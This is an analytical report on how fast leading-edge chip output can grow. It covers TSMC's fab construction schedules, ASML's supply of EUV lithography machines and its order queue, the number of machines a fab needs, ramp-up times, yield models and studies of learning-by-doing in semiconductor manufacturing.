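| Tainan, first new N3 fab | By April 2026 | Under way in April 2026 | No date given | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, further N3 fab | October 2026 | No date given | No date given | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | Under way in December 2022, complete by April 2026 | Under way in October 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto in Japan, second fab | February 2024 | Began in late 2025 | No date given | 2028 |

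All the production dates are planned dates for the start of volume production, so by Wei's rule each fab would need another one to two years to reach full output. The further Tainan fab, for example, would reach it between early 2029 and mid-2030.

The Japanese fab will have taken a little over two to a little over three years from the start of construction, which fits the rule, but about four to five years from the announcement. TSMC first planned to open it by the end of 2027 and has since changed the fab's process to N3.

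TSMC's second Arizona fab is expected to take more than four and a half years from the start of construction to production. In December 2022, TSMC said construction had begun and production would start in 2026. By April 2024, it had delayed the target to 2028. It later moved the target forward to the second half of 2027, and in October 2026 to the third quarter of that year, which may be only a small change because the earlier range already included that quarter. The longer history suggests that a company can slow or speed up a fab by many months as its view of demand changes, so part of a fab's schedule is the owner's choice.

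Arizona also shows how long it can take to start volume production after a building is finished. Construction was complete by April 2026 at the latest, so the gap will be at least 14 months. That is longer than the 11 months in the hypothetical example, so an empty shell may save less time than in that example.

Focus Taiwan, the English news service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported in April that TSMC was already building the lines at the first new fab in Tainan, so the 8 to 14 months from then to production cover only the last part of the work.

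The fab that TSMC announced in October is harder to fit to the rule, because production is due only 14 to 20 months after the announcement. Even if the project broke ground on the day of the announcement, it would have to be faster than VerWey's average for Taiwan to start production within 20 months. Blaschitz's 20-month example would just meet that deadline.

TSMC more likely has a head start. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the company has completed 20 fabs and packaging and testing plants in the city. The new fab can probably share power, water, chemical supplies and staff with them. TSMC may also have a shell or permits ready, or may be reusing a building planned for another node, but it has not said so. An existing or half-finished shell is plausible because the schedule looks much like Arizona's after the building was complete.

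A project started from scratch would therefore probably take longer. Evertiq reports that neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the new fab's capacity or cost, so its extra output is also unknown.

### How many fabs TSMC is building

Reports of the October call give different totals for the number of fabs TSMC is building. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*, a Taiwanese news report, says Wei put the number at nearly 25. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives nearly 20. 张's article quotes Wei on nearly 25 projects in its summary, but its transcript of the same speech has nearly 20 fabs.

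Nearly 20 is much more likely to be right. Wei broke the total down into 13 plants in Taiwan and 5 or 6 overseas, which makes 18 or 19. Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, had also said nearly 20 at an industry forum in September, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026). The higher number could be a mishearing or could include projects other than fabs.

The total of 20 includes advanced packaging plants, so not all of them will produce logic wafers. Some of the 13 in Taiwan may have barely started, because Wei said TSMC would build them over the next several years. The total also includes fabs for N2, whose annual capacity TSMC expects to more than double in 2027.

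In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging, which works out to at most $25 billion each. He gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

The programme is already straining the construction industry. TSMC used to build four or five fabs at once, and Hou said in September that a shortage of construction workers was now the biggest constraint, 凤凰网 reports. Two months earlier, TSMC's Huang told analysts that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". Huang was talking mainly about tool suppliers, and Hou's more specific account is probably the better guide to construction.

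The labor shortage limits what extra money can do in Taiwan. If a funder pays for a second shift at one site, the workers may come from another TSMC fab or one of TSMC's suppliers. The first fab would then open sooner, but the work they left would be delayed. Money could expand total construction capacity by bringing in workers from abroad, training new ones or moving more work into factories that make prefabricated parts, but all of these take time.

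Land in Taiwan is also scarce. Wei said in April that TSMC prioritizes the newest node when allocating its land there, because engineers need to work closely with the research teams nearby. An additional N3 fab in Tainan may therefore use space that TSMC would otherwise have kept for N2 or A14. Arizona and Japan have more room, but fabs there have taken longer.

### Terafab and the limits of money

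Terafab, a project of Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, is the most prominent attempt by a rich newcomer to build its own leading-edge fab. In January 2026, Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted a very large American fab that would make and package both logic and memory chips.

Wei said "No shortcuts" in April, in an answer that touched on Tesla and Intel, both of which he still counted as customers. In July, when asked about competition from Samsung and Intel, he said that switching to another manufacturer's process takes about five years. In that time the customer has to learn the technology and make test chips, and the manufacturer has to prepare capacity and ramp it up.

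This is harder for a newcomer, which can buy land, hire builders and order tools but also needs a working manufacturing process and engineers who have run one. If it develops the process itself, it will probably need longer than the five to seven years Wei gives for a new node, because it lacks TSMC's experience. Licensing a process or finding a partner saves time but makes it dependent on one of the few companies that have a leading-edge process.

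Wei has an interest in discouraging competitors. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC used its October call to assert its bargaining power more openly. But delays at US fabs give Wei's warning some support. TrendForce notes that TSMC's first Arizona fab was a year late, that Intel moved its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026, and that Samsung delayed its Texas fab to 2025. In February 2025, Intel delayed the Ohio fab again, to 2030 or 2031.

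A funder who paid for the building and promised to buy the chips could have removed some of the reasons for these delays. TrendForce attributes Samsung's delay to subsidies that had not arrived, and Intel was short of both cash and customers. The remaining delays, from permits and inexperienced builders, would affect Terafab as much as any other project.

By October 2026, TSMC was negotiating with Terafab over using the project's planned capacity, according to Wei. He said several kinds of deal were possible, but TSMC would have to run the fab. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) places the project in Texas, where TSMC had sent a team to look at sites for its own expansion.

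Under a deal with TSMC, Musk's companies might provide the money and perhaps the building for Terafab, while TSMC supplied the process and the engineers. This would avoid the years a newcomer needs to learn how to make leading-edge chips, but it would not shorten construction. If the companies agreed in December 2026 and started on permits immediately, the first production wafers would come in about February 2030, based on Exyte's average for the United States. To beat that date, the project would need permits or building work that were already well advanced, and TSMC would have to find staff and tools for it while building nearly 20 other plants.

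## Ordering and installing the machines

A fab can't make chips until its owner has installed the machines, which is why TSMC's second Arizona fab will start production more than a year after its building was complete.

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, many of which repeat one cycle. A deposition tool adds a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating on top, and an etcher removes the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection tools check the result before the next layer is added. The kind of tool in shortest supply limits the output of the whole line, as in an existing fab.

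### The main kinds of tool

Toolmakers rarely publish standard lead times, so the waits below are rough estimates of the time from order to delivery in an ordinary market.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Main makers | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest layers | ASML | 12 to 18 months |
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | Prints the coarser layers | ASML, Nikon, Canon | 9 to 15 months |
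| Etch | Removes exposed material | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | 6 to 9 months |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | 6 to 9 months |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks alignment | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | 6 to 12 months |

Waits in late 2026 were probably longer. For EUV they certainly were, because ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 machines by July.

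The supply of etch and deposition tools can probably grow faster than the supply of EUV machines, since several companies make these tools and none of them depends on a single maker of optics. But a chipmaker can't easily switch to whichever brand is available, because its engineers tune each step to a particular model and switching to another requires months of new tests.

After delivery, an EUV machine usually takes several months to install and test. It weighs well over 100 tonnes and arrives in dozens of crates. ASML's engineers reassemble and align it, and the chipmaker then runs test wafers until the results match those from its existing machines.

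### How many EUV machines ASML can make

ASML sells two types of EUV machine, and nearly all production uses the standard type, called low-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The newer High-NA type prints finer features, but ASML expected to ship only four or five in 2026. TSMC plans to adopt High-NA in 2030, according to 张's transcript, so its wafer output before then depends on low-NA machines.

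ASML sold 48 EUV machines for €11.6 billion in 2025, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript and summary of the earnings call. That is about €240 million each. The 48 probably include a few High-NA machines. In an interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*, chief executive Christophe Fouquet called the roughly 65 systems planned for 2026 an increase of more than 50%, which implies no more than 43 in 2025.

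The company announced its latest expansion in mid-July 2026. ASML (2026) said it would add 30% to its low-NA capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, which work with a film of water between lens and wafer. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) translates the percentages into machines:

| Year | Low-NA EUV | DUV immersion | Status |
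|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | 85 | 170 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | 110 | 220 | Under investigation in July |

By October, however, Fouquet was saying that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. ASML was looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity by more than 30%, but gave no new figure.

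At the end of 2025, ASML had a backlog of €38.8 billion, of which €25.5 billion was for EUV. At the 2025 average price, that is about 105 machines, or a year and a half of output at the 2026 rate, though the true number is probably lower because newer models cost more. ASML declined to give order figures in July but said that its backlog was still growing. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Roger Dassen says that low-NA orders for 2027 were close to complete and that ASML already had a significant number for 2028. Some customers had asked about 2029 and 2030.

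These figures are for new machines each year, so a large rise in ASML's output increases the world's lithography capacity by a much smaller percentage. Suppose chipmakers have an estimated 400 or so EUV machines at the end of 2026 and receive 85 more in 2027. If ASML then ships 110 in 2028 instead of another 85, a 30% increase, the extra 25 machines add about 5% to the 485 already in place. Even if a funder could pay for that whole increase, EUV capacity would be at most 5% higher at the end of 2028, before allowing for the higher speed of the new models.

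### Why ASML's output rises slowly

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser, supplied by the German company Trumpf, at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which glass would absorb, so the machine steers it with mirrors. Another German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors, and has to polish, coat and measure them to a precision of less than the width of an atom. ASML has no other supplier for the laser or the mirrors. Before Trumpf and Zeiss can deliver more, they have to add specialised equipment and trained people.

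ASML's shortage of immersion machines in early 2026 shows how long it can take to recover from planning for too few optics. During 2025 the company expected weak demand for these machines and told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer than customers turned out to want. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dassen said in July that this was why shipments were low in the first half of 2026, and that they would recover in the second. ASML still expected to ship only about as many immersion machines in 2026 as in 2025. Zeiss took perhaps a year to recover from the bad forecast, even though it had long made this type of lens in volume.

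Optics also prevent ASML from building more of its older EUV model, the NXE:3600D. That model needs its own version of the Zeiss optics, and Dassen expected ASML to run out of them around the end of 2026.

Inside ASML's own factory, the limit is the number of cabins, the clean enclosures in which workers assemble and test each machine, and the time each machine spends in one:

machines per year = cabins × 12 ÷ months per machine

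A hypothetical factory with 50 cabins that takes seven months to build each machine makes about 86 machines a year. Cutting the time to five and a half months raises output to about 109 without any new building. ASML plans to raise output in this way. Fouquet said that both 30% increases would fit into the company's existing cleanrooms. Dassen said the methods were shortening production time and moving prototypes and research machines out of cabins that could make machines for sale. He said suppliers were taking similar steps and drawing on earlier investments in the parts with the longest lead times.

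Such improvements come gradually. When an analyst asked how long new capacity would take if ASML decided on it that day, Dassen gave no number of months and offered the two annual steps of 30% as the best guide. Beyond 110 machines a year, ASML may need new cleanrooms, and its suppliers may need new factories. ASML would then face the same construction times as its customers.

Building and installing the machines also requires assembly workers and field engineers, who take months or years to train. The field engineers who install new machines also service and upgrade the old ones.

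Even so, ASML responded more quickly in 2026 than its long supply chain would suggest. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines that year and at least 80 the next. Three months later, it raised those figures to 65 and 85. Its 2026 sales forecast rose from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion in October, an increase of about 22% at the midpoint. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026) attributes the strong demand to AI. However, much of the added revenue came from immersion machines, upgrades and a shift toward higher-priced models, and EUV shipments rose by much less.

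### Making each machine faster

Machine counts understate capacity growth because each new model processes more wafers. ASML raised the rated speed of its current NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and its successor, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260. The new model will arrive in small numbers in 2027, and Fouquet expected it to help customers significantly from 2028, according to 黄 (2026), in *光刻机巨头CEO，发声*. Since ASML will also have stopped selling the slower 3600D, Dassen estimated that 2027's machines would add about 45% more wafer capacity than 2026's, although there would be only 30% more of them.

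Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already own. Dassen called this the easiest and fastest way for customers to get more output, and they were buying a lot of upgrades. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above a forecast of about €2.9 billion.

Upgrades matter most for N3. Fouquet said that new machines were going mainly to 2-nanometre production and later to 1.4-nanometre, while many upgrades were for the nodes before them. In a fab with 40 machines running at 220 wafers an hour, raising them all to 230 adds 4.5% to EUV capacity, as much as 1.8 new machines would, and needs no extra floor space. The fab has to stop each machine for the work, so it loses wafers when every machine is busy. It finishes more wafers after the upgrade only if EUV is the step that limits the line.

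Another advantage of upgrades for a funder is that they don't use ASML's scarce cabins. But chipmakers were already asking for as many upgrades as they could get, and asking ASML to release new ones sooner. Extra money would help only where a customer had held back because of cost, which is unlikely at TSMC.

### How many EUV machines a fab needs

The number of EUV machines that a fab needs depends on how often each wafer has to pass through one:

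machines = (wafer starts per month × EUV exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime)

TSMC doesn't publish the number of exposures per wafer, but 20 for N3 and 25 for N2 are reasonable assumptions, counting a layer twice if the machine prints it in two passes. At 10,000 wafer starts a month, that makes 200,000 exposures a month for N3 and 250,000 for N2. A month has about 730 hours, and the machines could plausibly be available for 90% of them.

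Speed is the hardest number to choose. The rating of 230 wafers an hour is for a fixed dose of light and a steady flow of wafers. Chipmakers often use a higher dose to print fine patterns cleanly, which slows each exposure. Machines also lose time switching between products, running test wafers, repeating faulty exposures and waiting for other tools. An average of 100 wafers an hour seems a sensible assumption, and 75 a cautious one.

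| Average speed while running | Exposures per machine per month | Machines for 10,000 N3 starts | Machines for 10,000 N2 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 wafers an hour (rated) | 151,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 65,700 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 75 wafers an hour | 49,300 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

If each machine processes 100 wafers an hour, a fab needs about three machines to start 10,000 N3 wafers a month. They would cost roughly €725 million at the 2025 average price. The same capacity at N2 requires about four. The operator of a small fab would also want a spare, because with only three machines, one breakdown stops a third of the fab's output.

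A DRAM wafer needs fewer EUV exposures than an N3 wafer, perhaps five on a recent process. One EUV machine could therefore handle about 13,000 DRAM wafers a month, compared with about 3,300 N3 wafers.

### Comparing the machines with chipmakers' plans

ASML plans to build about 150 low-NA EUV machines in 2026 and 2027 combined. In the second quarter of 2026, logic customers made up 51% of its system sales and memory customers 49%. If EUV machines are split the same way, logic makers will get about 75 of them. That split is uncertain because the sales shares cover every type of system.

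TSMC alone could use most of them to double its N2 capacity, as it plans to, and to equip its four new N3 fabs. It hasn't published wafer numbers for either, so suppose that doubling N2 adds 60,000 wafers a month and that each N3 fab makes 25,000.

| Expansion | Added wafer starts per month | Machines at 100 wafers an hour | Machines at 75 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 family | 60,000 | 23 | 30 |
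| Four N3 fabs | 100,000 | 30 | 41 |
| Total | 160,000 | 53 | 71 |

In the first case, 22 machines are left for Samsung, Intel, smaller chipmakers and TSMC's own preparations for A14, which should enter volume production in 2028. In the second case, only four are left. The estimate is crude because some machines for these fabs arrived before 2026, others will arrive after 2027, and TSMC can move machines from older lines. But it suggests that ASML's plans can roughly support the expansion TSMC has announced and leave little room for a large addition.

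ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic made by foundries. Some of the EUV machines that memory makers buy don't increase the number of wafers they can start, because their newer processes use EUV for more layers. Adding two EUV exposures to each of 300,000 DRAM wafers a month, for example, would take about nine machines with no increase in wafer output, though newer processes do fit more memory on each wafer.

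A fab short of EUV machines can, to some extent, use immersion machines instead, printing each fine layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. But immersion machines were in short supply too, and the extra passes require more deposition and etching, which shifts the shortage to the tools for those steps. Switching a chip already in production would also require new masks (the plates that carry its pattern) and new tests.

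### Whether tools limit TSMC

TSMC's public position on tool supply shifted during 2026. In July, Huang said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks because it worked with toolmakers "well in advance", in good times and bad. In October, according to 张's transcript, he acknowledged that tool supply was tight. He again said that TSMC planned early with its suppliers, but did not repeat that he foresaw no bottlenecks.

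ASML also came to expect a shortage. In July, Fouquet agreed with an analyst that the company had enough capacity to meet demand, but warned that customers were still revising their forecasts. By October, he expected the industry to be short of supply until at least 2028. Over those three months, demand seems to have grown faster than ASML could increase its planned capacity.

Each company's position suits its interests, since TSMC wants customers to believe that their wafers will arrive and ASML gains from a reputation for scarcity. Dassen told analysts in July that the current market gave ASML more flexibility on prices. But customers had also begun to make down payments on their orders, which Morningstar took as a sign that the demand was real. Chipmakers that expected to cancel would be less willing to pay in advance.

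TSMC was also talking only about its own plans, for which it had ordered machines early, while ASML was talking about all its customers. TSMC can have the machines it planned for while a memory maker, a newcomer or Samsung waits.

The N3 fab that TSMC announced in October, with production due in the first half of 2028, supports this reading. If installation takes as long as it did in Arizona, most of the fab's tools have to arrive during 2027. By July, ASML had almost no EUV machines left to sell for that year, so TSMC must either have reserved machines before it announced the fab or plan to take them from another of its projects.

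ASML's statement is therefore the relevant one for a funder. TSMC's early planning covers the fabs it already intended to build, which belong in the baseline. Extra money would have to pay for additional fabs, and ASML said it could not fully supply the machines for those.

At the start of 2026, ASML's sales for the year depended mainly on how quickly customers could get their new fabs ready, and some orders had slipped to 2027. As more cleanrooms open in 2027 and 2028, the supply of machines is more likely to be the constraint.

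### Buying a place in the queue

A chipmaker that places its first order in December 2026 will probably not get an EUV machine before 2028. More money won't change how many machines ASML can make in 2027. If ASML has 85 to deliver and a funder persuades it to send five to a particular chipmaker, the other customers get 80. That chipmaker's fab opens sooner, but another fab is delayed, so total output hardly changes.

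Diverting machines from other buyers can even reduce the number of accelerators when HBM is the scarcer part. Moving a machine from a DRAM maker to an N3 line would add about 3,300 logic wafers a month but could remove about 13,000 memory wafers.

The order of the queue matters when a customer isn't ready for its machine. Suppose one chipmaker's cleanroom is six months late while another has finished floor space and no machine. If the two swap delivery slots, a machine that would have spent six months in storage is used instead. A funder could compensate the first chipmaker for agreeing. Such swaps require compatible machines and ASML's agreement, and they can move only a few machines a year, but they would increase total wafer output.

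Larger gains have to come from toolmakers expanding their own capacity, and committing money early does more to help that than bidding high later. ASML began studying 110 machines for 2028 before it had orders for all of them, based on what customers said they would need. Firm orders with down payments for 2029 and 2030 would give ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf more reason to pay for buildings, equipment and staff now. A funder could also agree to share the loss if demand fell before they finished expanding. The extra machines would then add to the total supply without reducing the number other chipmakers receive, but few of them would be in production before 2029.

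The queue delays a project more if its owner already has a building. A new fab on an empty site takes two to three years to build by Wei's rule, so an EUV machine ordered at the start in December 2026 might arrive in time for installation if ASML still has a slot in 2028. An owner with a finished shell could have the rest of the fab ready in about a year and then wait another year or more for EUV machines. Spending on empty shells therefore saves time only if someone has also reserved the tools to put in them.

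## Raising output and yield once a fab opens

A new fab makes few wafers at first and, by Wei's rule of thumb, takes one to two years after opening to reach full output. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production at the end of 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that its capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026. At the end of 2025, the fab therefore had about 56% of the capacity expected a year later.

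### Why output rises slowly

Engineers have to qualify every tool, including EUV machines, by running test wafers until its results match those of other tools of the same type. Small differences matter because a wafer goes to whichever tool is free, and errors build up from layer to layer. TSMC now uses AI to compare the settings of new and existing machines. Tom's Hardware reports that this has cut more than 20% from the time needed to validate a tool and bring it into volume production.

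The new fab's whole process also has to match that of a fab that already works. Economist David Mowery described Intel's "copy exactly" method in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Intel copied everything, down to the length of the pipes, because its engineers did not understand the process well enough to know which differences were harmless. TSMC runs its largest sites on a common control system with standard recipes and tool settings, so engineers can apply a fix from one fab in the others.

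Customers then test chips from the new fab, even if they already buy the same design from an older one. A standard endurance test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a failure means finding the cause and starting again.

Chipmakers also install tools in stages, since the machines arrive over many months and the same engineers have to qualify them all. Suppose a fab designed for 25,000 wafers a month starts 5,000 a month in its first quarter and raises that monthly rate by 4,000 each quarter. It reaches full capacity 15 months after opening. In its first year it starts 132,000 wafers, 44% of what a fab at full capacity would start. If each wafer takes four months, it finishes about 68,000 by the end of that year.

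### How long a wafer spends in production

The usual way to estimate production time is to count mask layers, meaning the patterns that lithography machines print on the wafer:

production time = number of mask layers × days per layer

A well-run fab takes about 1.5 to 2 days to process each layer of a wafer, including the deposition, etching and cleaning that go with each pattern. TSMC does not publish its layer counts, but 80 is a reasonable assumption for a leading-edge node. At that count, a wafer would take 120 to 160 days, or about four to five months, before packaging.

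The lower figure matches one from Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, which puts typical production time at 120 days and promises to take only 50 (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Its figure for competitors is plausible, though Rapidus has an interest in making them look slow. Production time also tends to lengthen with each node. The consulting firm BCG says the number of mask layers has historically risen by 5% to 15% from one node to the next, which would add 6 to 24 days to the estimate above.

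Wafers spend much of this time waiting. They travel in batches of up to 25, and when a tool handles them one at a time, the rest of the batch waits. Rapidus plans to process wafers individually at every step, which shortens the waits but uses the tools less efficiently.

TSMC's accounts show a similar delay. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but did not appear in the company's revenue breakdown until the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, TSMC's inventory rose from 80 to 87 days of sales, mainly because of the N2 ramp.

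Long production times also slow improvement. An engineer who changes one of the first layers may wait four months for the finished chip's test results, which allows only about three consecutive full trials a year. Engineers can learn sooner by inspecting unfinished wafers or moving urgent batches ahead of others, but some faults appear only in a finished chip.

### How defects determine yield

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that survive production, from die yield, the share of dies on those wafers that work. A fab can lose very few wafers at each step, because the losses add up. If it loses one wafer in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, only about 90% reach the end.

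The simple formula behind the earlier estimate of Rubin's yield assumes that defects fall at random and that any one of them ruins a die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, and A and D are again the die's area and the number of defects per square centimetre. A times D is the average number of defects on a die.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch, for example, can put dozens of defects on one die and leave its neighbours untouched, so more dies survive than the simple formula predicts. The negative binomial formula allows for this:

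Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and a very high α gives the same result as the simple formula. The last column of this table uses an α of 2, a common assumption.

| Die area | Defects per square centimetre | Yield, simple formula | Yield with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 square centimetres | 0.4 | 4% | 15% |
| 8 square centimetres | 0.1 | 45% | 51% |
| 1 square centimetre | 0.4 | 67% | 69% |
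| 1 square centimetre | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

A Rubin compute die is close to 8 square centimetres, and a phone processor is about 1. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres. By the simple yield formula, cutting defects from 0.4 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the number of good dies from fewer than 3 to 29. The same improvement gives a phone-chip maker only 35% more good dies. Defects ruin a larger share of large dies, which is one reason phone and PC chips were the first to use N3, while most AI accelerators moved to it only in 2026.

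Published yields are hard to compare because chips differ in size. TSMC said in July that a memory test circuit on its future A14 node was yielding close to 90%, but such circuits are small, and an accelerator made on the same wafers would have a much lower yield.

The formula leaves out chips that are free of defects but too slow or too power-hungry to sell. Appleyard and colleagues call the processing errors behind many such losses "parametric" and note that they are more serious in new processes. HBM yield also suffers because one bad DRAM die can spoil a whole stack.

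### Spare circuits

Accelerator makers avoid many of these losses by including more circuits than they need. The full design of Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 identical processor blocks, but the main version on sale uses only 132. If a defect falls in one of the blocks, Nvidia can switch that block off and still sell the chip. The memory on a die usually has spare rows and columns for the same purpose.

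Suppose three-quarters of an 8-square-centimetre die consists of circuits with spares. As long as the spares don't run out, a defect ruins the die only if it falls in the other 2 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, spares raise the usable yield from 45% to exp(−0.2), or 82%. At 0.4 defects per square centimetre, they raise it from 4% to 45%.

Spare circuits make a new fab useful sooner, but they also reduce the gain from later improvements. In this example, cutting defects from 0.4 to 0.1 raises output by about 80%, compared with an elevenfold increase without spares. Once usable yield reaches 82%, further improvements to the process can raise output by at most another 22%.

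### What studies of learning have found

Economists measure improvement in chip production by the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time cumulative output doubles. Costs fall largely because yields rise.

The best-known study is Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used quarterly data on 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. The data covered shipments and average prices but not costs, which they had to infer. In their model, a company with a larger market share earns a larger margin:

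cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ price elasticity of demand)

They used an elasticity of 1.8, so a company with 18% of the market would have costs equal to 90% of the price. "Cost" here allows for the value of experience, since a company may sell a new chip at a loss to learn how to make it more cheaply.

Learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one, at home or abroad. Learning from one DRAM generation did little for the next. The effect was marginally significant in two of the seven generations and not significant in the other five. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) also found that companies learned most from their own production, but that learning carried over between generations much more widely in EPROMs, another kind of memory chip.

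Even with a learning rate of 20%, a fab's costs fall more slowly over time because each doubling of cumulative output takes longer. A fab with steady output takes one more month to double its first month's total, but another year to double its first year's total. At this learning rate, 10% more cumulative output lowers the cost of a chip by only about 3%.

Some of the measured learning may have other causes, such as better tools. Irwin and Klenow cite an earlier study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for current output and the passage of time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also finds weaker effects in DRAM when the model accounts for companies making several products at once, and finds that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

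Evidence on logic chips is newer. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of chip designers that buy from foundries, covering 2004 to 2019. Their estimate depends heavily on what they count as experience:

| Output counted as experience | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| The supplier's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
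| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% |

They prefer the last estimate, partly because late entrants started out with lower prices than the leaders had, as if they had learned from the leaders' experience. A supplier learned about seven times as much from making one more wafer itself as from one more made abroad. However, the survey doesn't identify individual foundries, so the model treats each country as a single supplier.

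These studies infer learning from prices. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied yield improvements directly and concluded that learning comes from deliberate work and is not just a by-product of volume. According to Appleyard and colleagues, an earlier version of the research used defect densities that fabs around the world reported over time. Fabs that assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving reduced parametric defects faster. New processes also did better when the development lab was near the fab and had the same equipment.

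Appleyard and colleagues found that fabs with high initial defect densities struggled to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. They also estimated costs for eight DRAM processes of the early 1990s, and found that poor early yields added almost $14 to the cost of one producer's chip, when an average chip cost $15 before yield losses. Starting late cost even more because prices fell so quickly. A chipmaker may therefore have good reason to open a fab before its process is ready.

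### N3's poor start and the N2 ramp

N3 had a difficult start. TSMC had already cut its targets for density, speed and power by about 10%, according to TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*. The first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. Customers adopted N3 more widely after TSMC introduced N3E, which has slightly looser dimensions and needs far fewer EUV layers. TSMC therefore solved the problem partly by changing the process, and making more N3B chips alone might not have been enough.

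N2 has gone better, even though it uses a new type of transistor. In April 2025, two quarters before mass production, its defect density was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC said that making many chips of many different designs reduces defects faster, because different designs expose different faults. 张's transcript shows that Wei still described N2's yield as good in October 2026.

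TSMC planned to start N2 production in five fab phases (separately built sections of a site) within a year, which SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, calls an unprecedented pace. TSMC expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's. Tom's Hardware used that figure to estimate that N2 capacity will reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The estimate also relies on unconfirmed reports that N3 reached 60,000 by the end of 2023.

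In the spring, TSMC planned to increase N2 capacity by about 70% a year through 2028, and in October it said that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. Both can be right if the first figure compares capacity at the end of each year and the second compares yearly averages, because the average is well below the year-end level while a node is still ramping. For example, if N2 capacity rises steadily from 20,000 wafers a month to 90,000 during 2026, it averages 55,000. If it then grows by 70% to 153,000 during 2027, it averages about 122,000, more than twice the 2026 average.

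Starting several fabs at once should also speed up learning if lessons move between them. TSMC says closer cooperation between its researchers and fab staff has made technology transfer 20% faster than for N3. But in July, TSMC expected the ramp to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, which would be $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion on third-quarter revenue.

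### How far money can speed up learning

More test wafers give engineers more data, but in a full fab they take the place of wafers for sale. If a fab uses an extra 5% of its wafer starts for experiments, it has to cut defects from 0.1 per square centimetre to just under 0.094 to make up the lost output, assuming an 8-square-centimetre die without spare circuits. With the spare circuits in the earlier example, it has to cut defects to about 0.074. The fab loses the output at once, while any gain arrives at least one production cycle later.

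Hatch and Mowery's results suggest that hiring more engineers is a better use of money, but the engineers need experience. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing new processes drew engineers away from older processes and disrupted learning there. If TSMC moved its best N3 engineers to a new fab, yields at the existing fabs might improve more slowly. Training new engineers avoids this problem but takes years.

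Money can help engineers learn faster to some extent, but they find rare faults only by making many wafers, and they need months to see the results of each change.

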